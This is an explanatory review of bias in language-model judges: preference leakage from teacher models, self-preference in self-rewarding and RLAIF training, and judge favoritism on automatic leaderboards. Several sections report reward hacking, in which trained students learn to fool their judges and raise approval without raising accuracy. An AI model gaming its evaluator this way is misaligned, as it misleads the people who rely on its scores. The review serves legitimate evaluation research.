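In the inheritance rows, a student of GPT-4o wrote the answers used to train a fresh copy of Mistral, so the second student never saw GPT-4o's text. Most of the leakage remained. GPT-4o's habits may have carried over partly because both students used the same base model, and a first student built on a different one might pass on fewer of them.

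Family membership alone produced much less leakage. The figure for older versions may understate the shared preferences, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges. When a judge chooses partly at random, its score moves toward zero.

Preference leakage can also occur when the judge is trained on output from the model it evaluates. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) trained Mistral-7B to judge using GPT-4's evaluations as examples. This judge was more accurate on standard tests than one trained on GPT-3.5's evaluations, but it favored GPT-4's answers even when they were worse. Both the verdicts and the written feedback in the training data contributed to this bias. A benchmark that uses a small open judge with no visible link to OpenAI could therefore still favor GPT-4 and, possibly, models trained on its output.

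Training a judge on model-written text doesn't always make it more partial. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, trained Llama 3.1 judges on answers by one Llama model, by several models or by people. The judges then compared news summaries by Llama, other models and people. The table shows how much more support the 8-billion-parameter judge gave Llama's summaries than the others, on a scale where 0 means equal support:

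| Training data for the judge | Extra support for Llama's summaries |
|---|---|
| None added | 0.258 |
| Answers by one Llama model | 0.193 |
| Answers by four models | 0.159 |
| Answers by people | −0.013 |

Even training on Llama's own answers reduced the preference. The study has no reference judgment for the summaries, so part of the original preference may have been deserved. After training on human answers, the small judge gave every source almost exactly a 50% chance of winning, so it may have become fairer or may have stopped telling good summaries from bad ones.

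### How the student learned

Li and colleagues mixed each generator's answers with data from either people or a range of other models, keeping the total at 30,000 examples. The generator's share was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100%. Leakage rose with the share, and the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared. So a developer who adds a modest amount of GPT-4o's text to a large dataset could still get a slight advantage from a GPT-4o judge.

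The way the student uses its teacher made a larger difference. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's answers, gave the 23.6% leakage score above. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model toward the preferred answer in a pair and away from the other, gave a score of 5.2%. For DPO, the researchers first trained the student on human-written answers, then had the teacher choose between two answers to each prompt. Putting four of the teacher's answers in an untrained student's prompt as examples gave a score of −2.7%.

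Li and colleagues connect the lower DPO figure to earlier findings that pairwise training causes less memorization. The teacher's role also changed under DPO, where it chose between answers instead of writing them. Running DPO on pairs that contain the teacher's own text would show whether the training method or the text matters more.

The effect of student size is less clear, and the researchers reversed their view of it. In 2025, they compared only Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, reported that larger students leak more, and suggested that larger models are better at learning hidden preferences. In the published version, they tested 13 students from three model families and concluded that smaller students leak more, reasoning that small models mainly learn features that recur often, such as format. The 13 leakage scores range from 23.4% to 35.4%. In the Llama 3 family, they fall from 26.8%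 for the smallest student to 23.4% for the largest, but among the five Qwen-2.5 students, the middle-sized one has the highest score.

### Judges react to style without recognizing their students

The judges in these experiments mostly couldn't identify their students' text. Each judge was asked which of two answers came from a student trained on its data. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama's result is well below chance, though Li and colleagues describe the results as close to random. The tests of self-recognition showed that models often claim the better-looking answer as their own. People preferred both rival students to Llama's, so if Llama chose that way, it would usually pick the wrong answer.

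A small classifier, BERT, identified which of the three teachers had trained the student that wrote an answer with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemini showed the most preference leakage but was poor at recognizing its students, which suggests that a judge can respond to inherited features without identifying their source.

To identify those features, the researchers had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the answers before Gemini 2.0 and the other judges saw them. Each version removed one kind of feature while aiming to keep the meaning:

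| Version of the answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that style and format matter most. The Llama–Gemini column supports this, but in the other column, changing only the wording removed almost three quarters as much leakage as removing style. Using any single model to do the rewriting gives both students some of that model's habits, which could reduce leakage whatever feature the instructions target. A useful control would be to ask Qwen to copy each answer with as few changes as possible.

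Leakage also varied by topic. It was lowest for mathematics (7.7%), between 16% and 21% for business, daily life, science and writing, and highest for programming (31.4%). The researchers attribute this to subjectivity and count programming as a subjective topic, although a program often either works or doesn't. The judges read the code without running it, so they may have relied on layout, comments and explanations instead, as judges may also have done in the rubric tests on LiveCodeBench.

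### Attempts to correct the judge

Li and colleagues tested five corrections on comparisons that had human verdicts, with GPT-4 as the "target" model. Their measure, error bias, is algebraically identical to the score Wataoka and colleagues used on Chatbot Arena votes, expressed in percentage points. Zero means errors are equally common in both directions. GPT-4's error bias was 17.8 before correction. An instruction to be impartial left it at 18.3, and paraphrasing left it at 18.7. A request for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. Auto-calibration, which estimates one average bias from separate examples and subtracts it from every comparison, raised it to 20.7. Contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from examples similar to the case at hand, lowered it to 7.3.

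These results are hard to apply to leakage. The paper's appendix describes each pair as one answer by GPT-4 and one by a student such as Vicuna, an open model trained on the output of GPT models. Favoring GPT-4 in such a pair is ordinary self-preference, while leakage would favor the student's answer. The measure also rises when the target's answers are usually better, even if the judge has no bias toward the target. A cleaner test would pair GPT-4's students with unrelated models of similar quality.

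### Evidence outside the original experiment

Li and colleagues checked for leakage in real rankings by comparing AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. Among the 41 models on both lists, three sizes of Vicuna ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 Preview, the judge itself, ranked one place higher. The researchers take this as a sign that leakage can distort a leaderboard more than self-preference does. But the difference between the two effects is a third of a place, and the Vicuna average comes from a total of four places across three models. GPT-4 Preview was also near the top, so it had little room to rise. Models that learned nothing from GPT can also differ by a place or more between the two lists, because the lists use different questions.

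*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found no leakage in a test with newer models. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to write 4,000 training conversations for a dental hygiene coach, then trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored the trained models' answers to 200 new scenarios. If a Claude judge favors models trained on Claude's text, the scores it gives should rise relative to GPT's as the amount of training data grows.

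On a 0-to-1 scale for correctness, Claude's lead over GPT grew from 0.059 to 0.168 with the Qwen student but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 with the Granite student. None of the seven qualities showed the predicted change in both students. DeShong and colleagues therefore report no evidence of bias toward the source of the data.

The design could easily miss leakage, though. Claude generated all of the synthetic data at every size, so its share stayed the same as the amount grew. If 1,000 conversations are enough to teach a student Claude's habits, more would add nothing. Claude gave higher scores than GPT for correctness and safety at every size, but this could be due to leakage or to Claude being a more lenient judge. A student trained on another model's conversations would distinguish the two explanations, but the study didn't include one. The study also tests direct scoring on a narrow task,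 while Li and colleagues used open-ended comparisons, where style has more influence.

### Why leakage is hard to rule out

The original experiment could detect leakage because its students were copies of one model trained on data from different, known teachers. A released model has no such copies to compare, so if GPT-4o rates it higher than Gemini does, the reason could be leakage, a difference in strictness between the judges, or a quality that raises only GPT-4o's scores. Separating these explanations directly would require a version of the model trained without GPT text.

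A model's training data would at least show whether preference leakage is a concern, but most developers don't publish it, and even an honest list of sources could miss indirect links. A developer might use answers from an open model without knowing that it had learned from GPT-4o. The inheritance experiment suggests that such a link can pass on most of the effect. Training data collected from the web can also include text written by chatbots.

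Li and colleagues propose using a detector of related models to flag or adjust suspect verdicts. Their BERT classifier's success is encouraging, but it had to choose among only three possible teachers, each the sole source of its student's new training data. A commercial model may have learned from many generators and from people, in unknown proportions. Similar text also doesn't prove that two models are related, since their developers can independently train toward the same popular style.

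Incomplete information about training data also limits rules that exclude related judges. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on custom tasks, can drop every judge that shares a vendor with the candidate. This prevents judges from favoring their own vendor's models, but it would still allow GPT-4o to judge a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers.

Developers who control both training and evaluation can guard against preference leakage by using a different judge for each. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, built a system that ranks children's stories by how well they reflect a given culture. One judge supplied the scores for training, and a judge from another family supplied the labels for the final test. The second judge had no role in training, tuning or choosing between versions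 of the system. Nahhas and colleagues call this arrangement leakage-free, but that is true only if the two judges don't share preferences through their own training data, and choosing judges from different families doesn't guarantee this.

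## When a model is trained on its own or a relative's judgments

Nahhas and colleagues did not use their training judge in the final test. This keeps the judge's preferences from directly affecting the test score, but they can still shape the model during training. A training judge can influence a student model without writing any text, because its scores determine which of the student's own answers the student learns to repeat. The judge is often the student itself or a larger model from the same family.

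### Three loops

Self-refinement changes an answer but not the model. The model writes an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it using the criticism. It then grades the new version and keeps it only if the grade improves. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran this loop for ten rounds, showing the model only the latest version and criticism each time.

Self-rewarding training changes a model by training it on its own grades. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B on a few thousand examples of answering and grading. In each later round, the model sampled four answers to every new prompt and graded each answer three times from 0 to 5. It was then trained with DPO to prefer the answer with the highest average grade over the one with the lowest, and the newly trained model started the next round.

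In RLAIF, the judge is usually a separate model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 Large compare pairs of answers in both orders. They used its verdicts to train a reward model, a smaller network that predicts which answer the judge would prefer. The reward model then scored the answers of the student, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, during reinforcement learning. In a direct version of the method, the judge scores the student's answers itself.

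### When a bonus for the judge's own text cancels

Suppose a judge adds one point to every answer it wrote, plus up to one more point for text it finds predictable. These are invented scores for three answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Quality | With the bonus for own text | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own, less predictable | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| The judge's own, more predictable | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
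| Another model's | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If the judge wrote every answer in the pool, its bonus for its own text has no effect. The gap between the two answers is 0.6 points with or without the bonus, so training still pushes the model toward the better one. The bonus also cancels out in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that subtracts a group's average score from each answer's score.

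The bonus matters once the pool includes another model's answer. The judge's own 7.0 answer then beats the other model's better 7.5 answer, and the model is trained to copy the judge's text. A pipeline like the one in *Olmo 3*, which collects answers from many models, has this risk if the pool includes answers from the judge or its relatives.

The bonus for predictability differs between answers by the same model, so it doesn't cancel, and it puts the 6.4 answer ahead of the 7.0 one. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyzes an extreme case in which a model's reward for an answer is just the log-probability it gives that answer. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each round of training squares the odds between them, the more likely answer rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%, whether or not it is better.

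*Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies the cancellation argument to monitoring. It compares the training judge's scores during training with those of a stronger judge from another family. A fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's score curve up or down by a constant amount, so it can't widen the gap between the two curves over time. The argument holds only while the bias stays fixed, and a judge's bias could change as the student's style changes.

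### Self-refinement raises the grade more than the quality

Xu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, mostly on translation into English from four less widely used languages. Grades ranged from −25 for the worst translation to 0 for a perfect one. They defined self-bias as a model's grade for its own translation minus a reference score, which usually came from an automatic metric that compares the translation with a human one.

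In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to be diabetic as one about rats that had developed diabetes. Two rewrites changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but left the mistake in place. GPT-4's grade for its translation rose from −11 to 0, while the human grade was −11 both before and after the rewrites.

Self-bias grew over the ten rounds in all the models. One graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations from the start and the end for each of three models and found no measurable improvement. Measured against the student's marks, self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. Refinement did make the translations more fluent, according to an automatic metric. It also helped on a task where the model had to use about 30 given words in a text. GPT-3.5's success rate rose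 from about 2% initially to about 20% by the fifth round, though its own estimate of its success rate rose faster.

A constant bonus for the judge's own text can't explain the growth, since it would inflate every round equally. Selection could explain it even if the judge had no preference for its own writing, because the loop keeps a rewrite when its grade goes up and so keeps the rewrites that the judge overrates. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern when three open models each used their own grades to pick the best of several translations. With Llama 2 7B, self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one sample to 20.9 with 32. But any judge that makes random errors would show some increase. If all the answers are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of one point, the top-graded answer is overrated by about 1.0 point on average with four samples and 2.1 points with 32.

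Larger model size and outside feedback both reduced the bias. The bias leveled off after five rounds in the largest Llama 2 model but kept growing in the two smaller ones. When a separate feedback model marked the errors, the translations improved, and GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice almost completely. But that feedback model had access to the correct translation, so the experiment doesn't show that an unrelated judge without it would have helped.

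### Gains from self-rewarding training and RLAIF

Yuan and colleagues measured the win rate of their model, which was built on Llama 2, against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge. The rate was 9.9% after the initial training, 15.4% after one round of self-rewarding and 20.4% after two. GPT-4 is unrelated to Llama 2, so same-family favoritism can't explain the gain. A shared preference for long answers might explain part of it, because the average answer more than doubled in length.

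The human evidence is limited but is consistent with these results. Three of the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and the later versions beat the baseline by wider margins. The model also became slightly better at judging. Its choices matched human rankings on 81.7% of pairs at the end, up from 78.7% after the initial training. But its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-rewarding rounds.

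*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method on Llama 3 8B with a control for length. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.9% to 35.5% between the first and fourth rounds, while answers stayed about the same length. So the improvement, as measured by an automatic judge, didn't require longer answers.

Newer experiments also found that self-judging didn't make the judge worse. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model trained on its own verdicts about moral arguments. On pairs it could decide both before and after training, it picked the argument that people preferred about 82% of the time in both cases. *StraTA* (2026) trained agents to find faults in their own steps. Their accuracy, measured against GPT-5.5's judgments, rose from 72.6% to 90.1% in 50 training steps, though the self-judgment was only a small addition to a reward for completing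 the task.

Lee and colleagues have the best human evidence, since all their win rates come from human raters. Raters preferred the RLAIF student's summaries to those of the model before reinforcement learning 71% of the time. The figure was 68% when the judge was the same size as the student, and 73% when the training labels came from people. In a direct comparison, raters did not prefer the student trained on human labels to the one trained on AI labels, or the reverse, so the same-family judge did no visible harm.

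Self-preference had little chance to affect the main RLAIF experiments, though, because the pairs that PaLM 2 labeled came from collections published in 2020 and 2022, before PaLM 2 existed. The direct version of RLAIF is a closer test because, on helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model that the student started from. Raters still preferred the trained student to that starting model 66% of the time. But the student wrote all the answers being judged, so any constant bonus from self-preference would have largely canceled out. Lee and colleagues also didn't test whether an unrelated AI judge would have produced a better student.

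### Training against related and unrelated judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to making the missing comparison. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 students on GSM8K problems with GRPO, using judges from several families. The judges saw no answer key, but Wang used one to check the results and detect reward hacking, in which a student earns more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of improving.

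The table shows the results for the student with 0.5 billion parameters, which started with an accuracy of 33%. "Starting skill" is the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The "fooled share" is the rise in the judge's acceptance of wrong answers, as a share of the largest rise possible:

fooled share = (later acceptance rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

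| Judge | Starting skill | Fooled share late in training | Student's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 98% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 83% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 85% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 37% | 33% |

Among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges, the one from the student's own family was the hardest to fool, but it was also the most skilled. Among judges of similar skill, Qwen2.5-3B was easier to fool than Llama-3.1-8B and about as easy to fool as OLMo-2-7B, and the three least skilled judges showed a similar order. So judges from the student's own family were not consistently easier to fool. However, all the students were Qwen models, so the table can't separate a family effect from differences in how easily each judge is fooled in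 general.

Wang also found that training mostly made the students more consistent. After 50 steps with the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the larger student (1.5 billion parameters) gained 23 points in accuracy when it sampled answers at random, but only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always chose the most likely next token. Rewarding correct answers directly had a similar effect at that stage, so a student can concentrate on its most predictable answers even without a biased judge.

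Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about GSM8K answers, using a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval wasn't inflated and accuracy rose by about three points.

Zhou then had other models judge the same student's wrong answers, before and after training. The last column applies Wang's formula:

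| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the student itself) | 65% | 91% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 17% |

The student had learned to write errors that also fooled Gemma, which was not used in its training, so most of the weaknesses it exploited were not specific to Qwen. Llama was much harder to fool, as in Wang's experiment.

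Zhou also trained the Qwen student against a Llama judge, which left a gap of 40 points between the judge's approval rate and the student's true accuracy. The published error rates imply that this gap was already about 33 points before training. When the student was its own judge, the gap grew from 51 to 74 points. Self-judging could explain the difference, but so could Llama being harder to fool in general. The 40-point figure also has an uncertainty of 9 points and comes from a smaller set of questions. Training both Qwen and Llama students, each against judges from both families, would separate the two explanations.

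### A planted preference that only a relative passes on

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) did find a difference between related and unrelated judges, although it tested something other than self-preference. In the experiment, small Llama and Qwen students wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, made to favor one animal, for example with the instruction "You love elephants." It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. A second student trained with a judge that favored a different animal, and the researchers compared the two students' preferences.

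The student's preference shifted toward its judge's animal in 17 of the 46 valid versions of the experiment, even though the lists named no animals. Removing the difference between the two judges' scores removed the effect. When the judge came from the other model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer. These judges also scored the lists differently depending on their animal, but they favored different lists, which didn't move the student's preference toward that animal.

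The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7% and rarely changed the student's answers. But the result shows how a related judge can influence a student when every sample comes from that student, through small differences in how the judge scores those samples that don't cancel out.

### Rubric rewards

Hidden preferences of this kind might matter less when the judge has to check specific criteria. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept the rubrics and the starting model fixed and trained students with three judges (two Qwen models and Claude Sonnet). The students were of comparable quality, though the one trained with the Claude judge learned to write longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results, so any favoritism toward Claude's preferences should have helped that student.

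Reward hacking doesn't require a related judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B student on medical questions with one of two OpenAI models as judge. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the criteria that the judge had started to mark as met. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

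Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues also tried Qwen3-30B as a judge of the Qwen student's medical answers. It wrongly passed 37% of all criteria, compared with 10% for GPT-4o-mini. The higher rate could reflect family favoritism or general leniency. They didn't use Qwen3-30B for training.

Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, so that training stalls and deteriorates sooner. They leave testing this to future work, and no published experiment appears to have measured the effect.

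The over-passing found in rubric judges wouldn't fully cancel out even when comparing answers by a single student. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of failed criteria, an answer with ten failures appears to have seven on average, and an answer with two appears to have 1.4. The gap shrinks from 8 to 5.6, but the better answer still scores higher. The greater danger is a judge that consistently overlooks particular kinds of failure, because a student can then earn more reward by failing in those ways. A related judge may be more likely to do this if it shares the student's blind spots.

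## How judge favoritism can distort automatic leaderboards

A biased judge can also mislead people who never train a model. Developers and customers choose models partly by their rank on public leaderboards, and three well-known leaderboards (MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard) use a language model as the judge. All three first used a version of GPT-4 to judge candidates that included other GPT models.

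### From verdicts to a ranking

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 grades each of a model's 160 answers out of 10, and the average is the model's score.

The other two leaderboards use pairwise comparison. They compare each candidate with a single baseline model to reduce the number of calls to the judge, and the candidate's score is its win rate against that baseline. AlpacaEval 2.0 also uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long.

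Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied preference leakage.) The judge first writes its own solution to the prompt, then rates on a five-step scale which answer is better and by how much. It compares each pair of answers in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per candidate, and a heavy loss counts for more than a narrow one. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the verdicts into a win rate by giving each candidate a strength and predicting the result of a comparison from the difference between two strengths.

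| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80, with follow-ups | 805 | 500 |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Baseline | none | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) |
| Score | average mark out of 10 | length-adjusted win rate | win rate |

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) noted that Arena-Hard's judge and baseline are both versions of GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge and baseline are the same model. A model family that supplies the judge can therefore benefit from favoritism both when its models are candidates and when one of them is the baseline.

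Suppose a judge adds a bonus of 0.2 for its own family, in the sigmoid model used earlier for the DBG score. Two candidates write answers exactly as good as the baseline's, and only one of them belongs to the judge's family:

| Baseline | Win rate of the judge's relative | Win rate of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated family | 55% | 50% |
| From the judge's family | 50% | 45% |

A baseline from the judge's family lowers both candidates' win rates by five points, so the gap between them stays the same and the family's candidate keeps its advantage. The baseline gains too, because its own score is always 50%. An outside model that should have scored 52% would get 47% and rank below the baseline.

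The baseline's strength matters as well. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tried 22 models in turn as the baseline on Arena-Hard v2.0, with five judges, and repeated the test on AlpacaEval. The paper favors a middling model as the baseline. If nearly all candidates beat the baseline, or nearly all lose to it, their scores bunch together. This reduces the effect of favoritism in points, but it also shrinks the real differences between candidates, so favoritism can still distort the ranking.

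### The first figures, from 2023

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that three LLM judges and human experts gave six models on MT-Bench. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than the experts did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. Both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The researchers left open whether the higher win rates GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave themselves were due to bias.

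Human error could account for part of the 10% gap between GPT-4's win rate under its own judging and under human judging. Suppose the best model in a group writes the better answer in 85% of its comparisons. People who misjudge one pair in five would give it a win rate of 71%, while a judge that misjudges one in ten would give it 78%. GPT-4 was the strongest of the six models, so a judge that made fewer errors than people would have raised its win rate without favoring it.

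Self-preference probably didn't affect GPT-4's rank on MT-Bench, where it scored 8.99, well ahead of GPT-3.5 at 7.94 and the best Vicuna model at 6.39. The scores of models trained on ChatGPT's text are harder to interpret. The base model LLaMA-7B scored 2.74. Training it on about 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, raised that score to 5.95 but raised its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers, and that people may roughly share this preference. Much of the gain is surely real, because a base model hasn't learned to hold a conversation, but the score doesn't show how much came from answering questions better and how much from writing like ChatGPT.

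### The same answers with other judges

Rerunning a leaderboard with another judge keeps the answers fixed, so any change in the ranking comes from the judging. Li, Chiang and colleagues did this for 20 models on Arena-Hard and compared each ranking with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical orders:

| Judge | Rank correlation with human votes |
|---|---|
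| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.952 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.770 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.705 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined | 0.965 |

They also checked whether the GPT-4 Turbo judge favored OpenAI's models over Anthropic's. The next table shows how many places higher (+) or lower (−) each model ranked than in human votes on difficult prompts:

| Model | GPT-4 Turbo judges | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini judge |
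|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | +1 | +1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0 | −2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | +1 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | +1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 | −1 |
| Claude 2.0 | −2 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | −1 | +3 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the only judge, the GPT models ranked an average of 0.6 places too high and the Claude models 1.0 place too low. (The paper gives −0.8 for Claude, apparently because it divides the total for four models by five.) After Gemini was added as a judge, the GPT models averaged 0.4 places too low and the Claude models 0.5 too high. Li, Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign of smaller self-bias, which is reasonable for the two families as groups. But the individual placements didn't get more accurate. The nine models were a total of seven places away from their human ranks before the change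 and eight after it.

These shifts are small, and some may be due to chance. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged the same two models' answers to the 500 main prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 more than once. Repeating the default setup unchanged moved the total score by about one point and changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. A rerun with a different judge therefore needs an unchanged rerun for comparison.

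Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found much larger shifts with newer judges. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from 2025, covering nine models, and had five judges decide each one in both orders. Their main measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine models make 36 pairs. The table adds how much more support each judge gave its own provider's models than the human voters did, and than judges from other providers did (calculated from the published averages):

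| Judge | Tau with human ranking | Pairs reversed | Extra for own provider, compared with voters | Compared with other providers' judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 | +15.5 points | +11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 | −10.4 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 | +10.1 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 | +7.2 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 | −7.4 | −13 |

Human votes put Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine. With Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, it came fourth.

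That looks like same-family favoritism, but the last column makes it less certain. The two judges from outside Anthropic disagreed about Anthropic's models: GPT-6 Luna supported them 24.5 points more than voters did, and Flash-Lite supported them 11 points less. Opus and Sonnet fall between the two, so their verdicts could reflect a preference that some other companies' judges share. The evidence of favoritism is stronger for Flash-Lite, which supported Google's models more than any other judge did. Luna's results should be read with caution because it ran with reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether that caused its poor agreement with voters.

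Favoritism can also enter through the labels a benchmark relies on. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) presents AlignEval, which scores models on how well they judge other models' answers. The GPT-based version ranks GPT-4o second, and the Claude-based version ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. The paper describes this as self-preference bias.

### How close neighboring models are

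Whether favoritism changes a ranking depends on how far apart neighboring models score. Awuni and colleagues compared their 6.7-point family lift with the gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 on May 7, 2026. The lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points.

They present this only as a comparison of scale, because the lift comes from direct comparisons between families, while AlpacaEval's figure is a length-adjusted win rate against one baseline. A bonus also has less effect on lopsided comparisons, as in the DBG example. A bonus that adds 6.7 points between equal models would raise an 80% win rate by about 4 points, which is still several times the median gap.

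Arena-Hard's published scores from 2024 were about as close together, with a median gap of 1.2 points in the top ten and a largest gap of 5.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 79.3% and GPT-4o second with 79.2%, even though a GPT model was the judge. The margins of error were about two points either way, so the order of those two means little with or without favoritism. The 4.6-point bonus GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench would have been enough to move a model several places on either list.

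A change of style can have an even larger effect. Li, Chiang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5% to 53.5%. They then added length and formatting (headings, bold text and lists) to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each model's strength apart from these features. With this "style control", the detailed version scored 39.8%, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7%. The adjustment should also remove favoritism that works through length or formatting, but it can't remove a preference for a family's wording or mistakes.

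### What a high correlation can hide

Defenders of automatic leaderboards point out that the rankings closely match human votes. For the 20 models that Li, Chiang and colleagues compared, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.932 for Arena-Hard, 0.919 for AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.899 for MT-Bench. Applying style control to both Arena-Hard and the human votes raised Arena-Hard's correlation to 0.986.

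These figures are good evidence that the judges can tell strong models from weak ones. They are poor evidence against favoritism, as the formula for the rank correlation (Spearman's) shows:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank changes) / (n × (n² − 1))

If a judge moves one of 20 models from fourth place to second, the models that were second and third each fall one place. The squared rank changes are 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6, so the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is 1 − 36/7,980 ≈ 0.995. The change could still matter a great deal to the company that makes the model.

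A whole family can also move up the ranking without lowering the correlation much. If five models from one family, scattered through the list, each move up one place past a model from another family, the squared rank changes add up to 10 and the correlation is still 0.992. Arena-Hard's correlation of 0.932 corresponds to a sum of about 90, fifteen times the sum in the first example.

The correlation is also high partly because the models differ so much in strength. The 20 models included Claude 3 Opus, which won 60.4% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, and Llama 2 70B, which won 11.6%. No plausible amount of favoritism would reverse their ranking, and every pair like this raises the correlation. MT-Bench's correlation was 0.899 even though its scores could confidently separate only 22.6% of the pairs.

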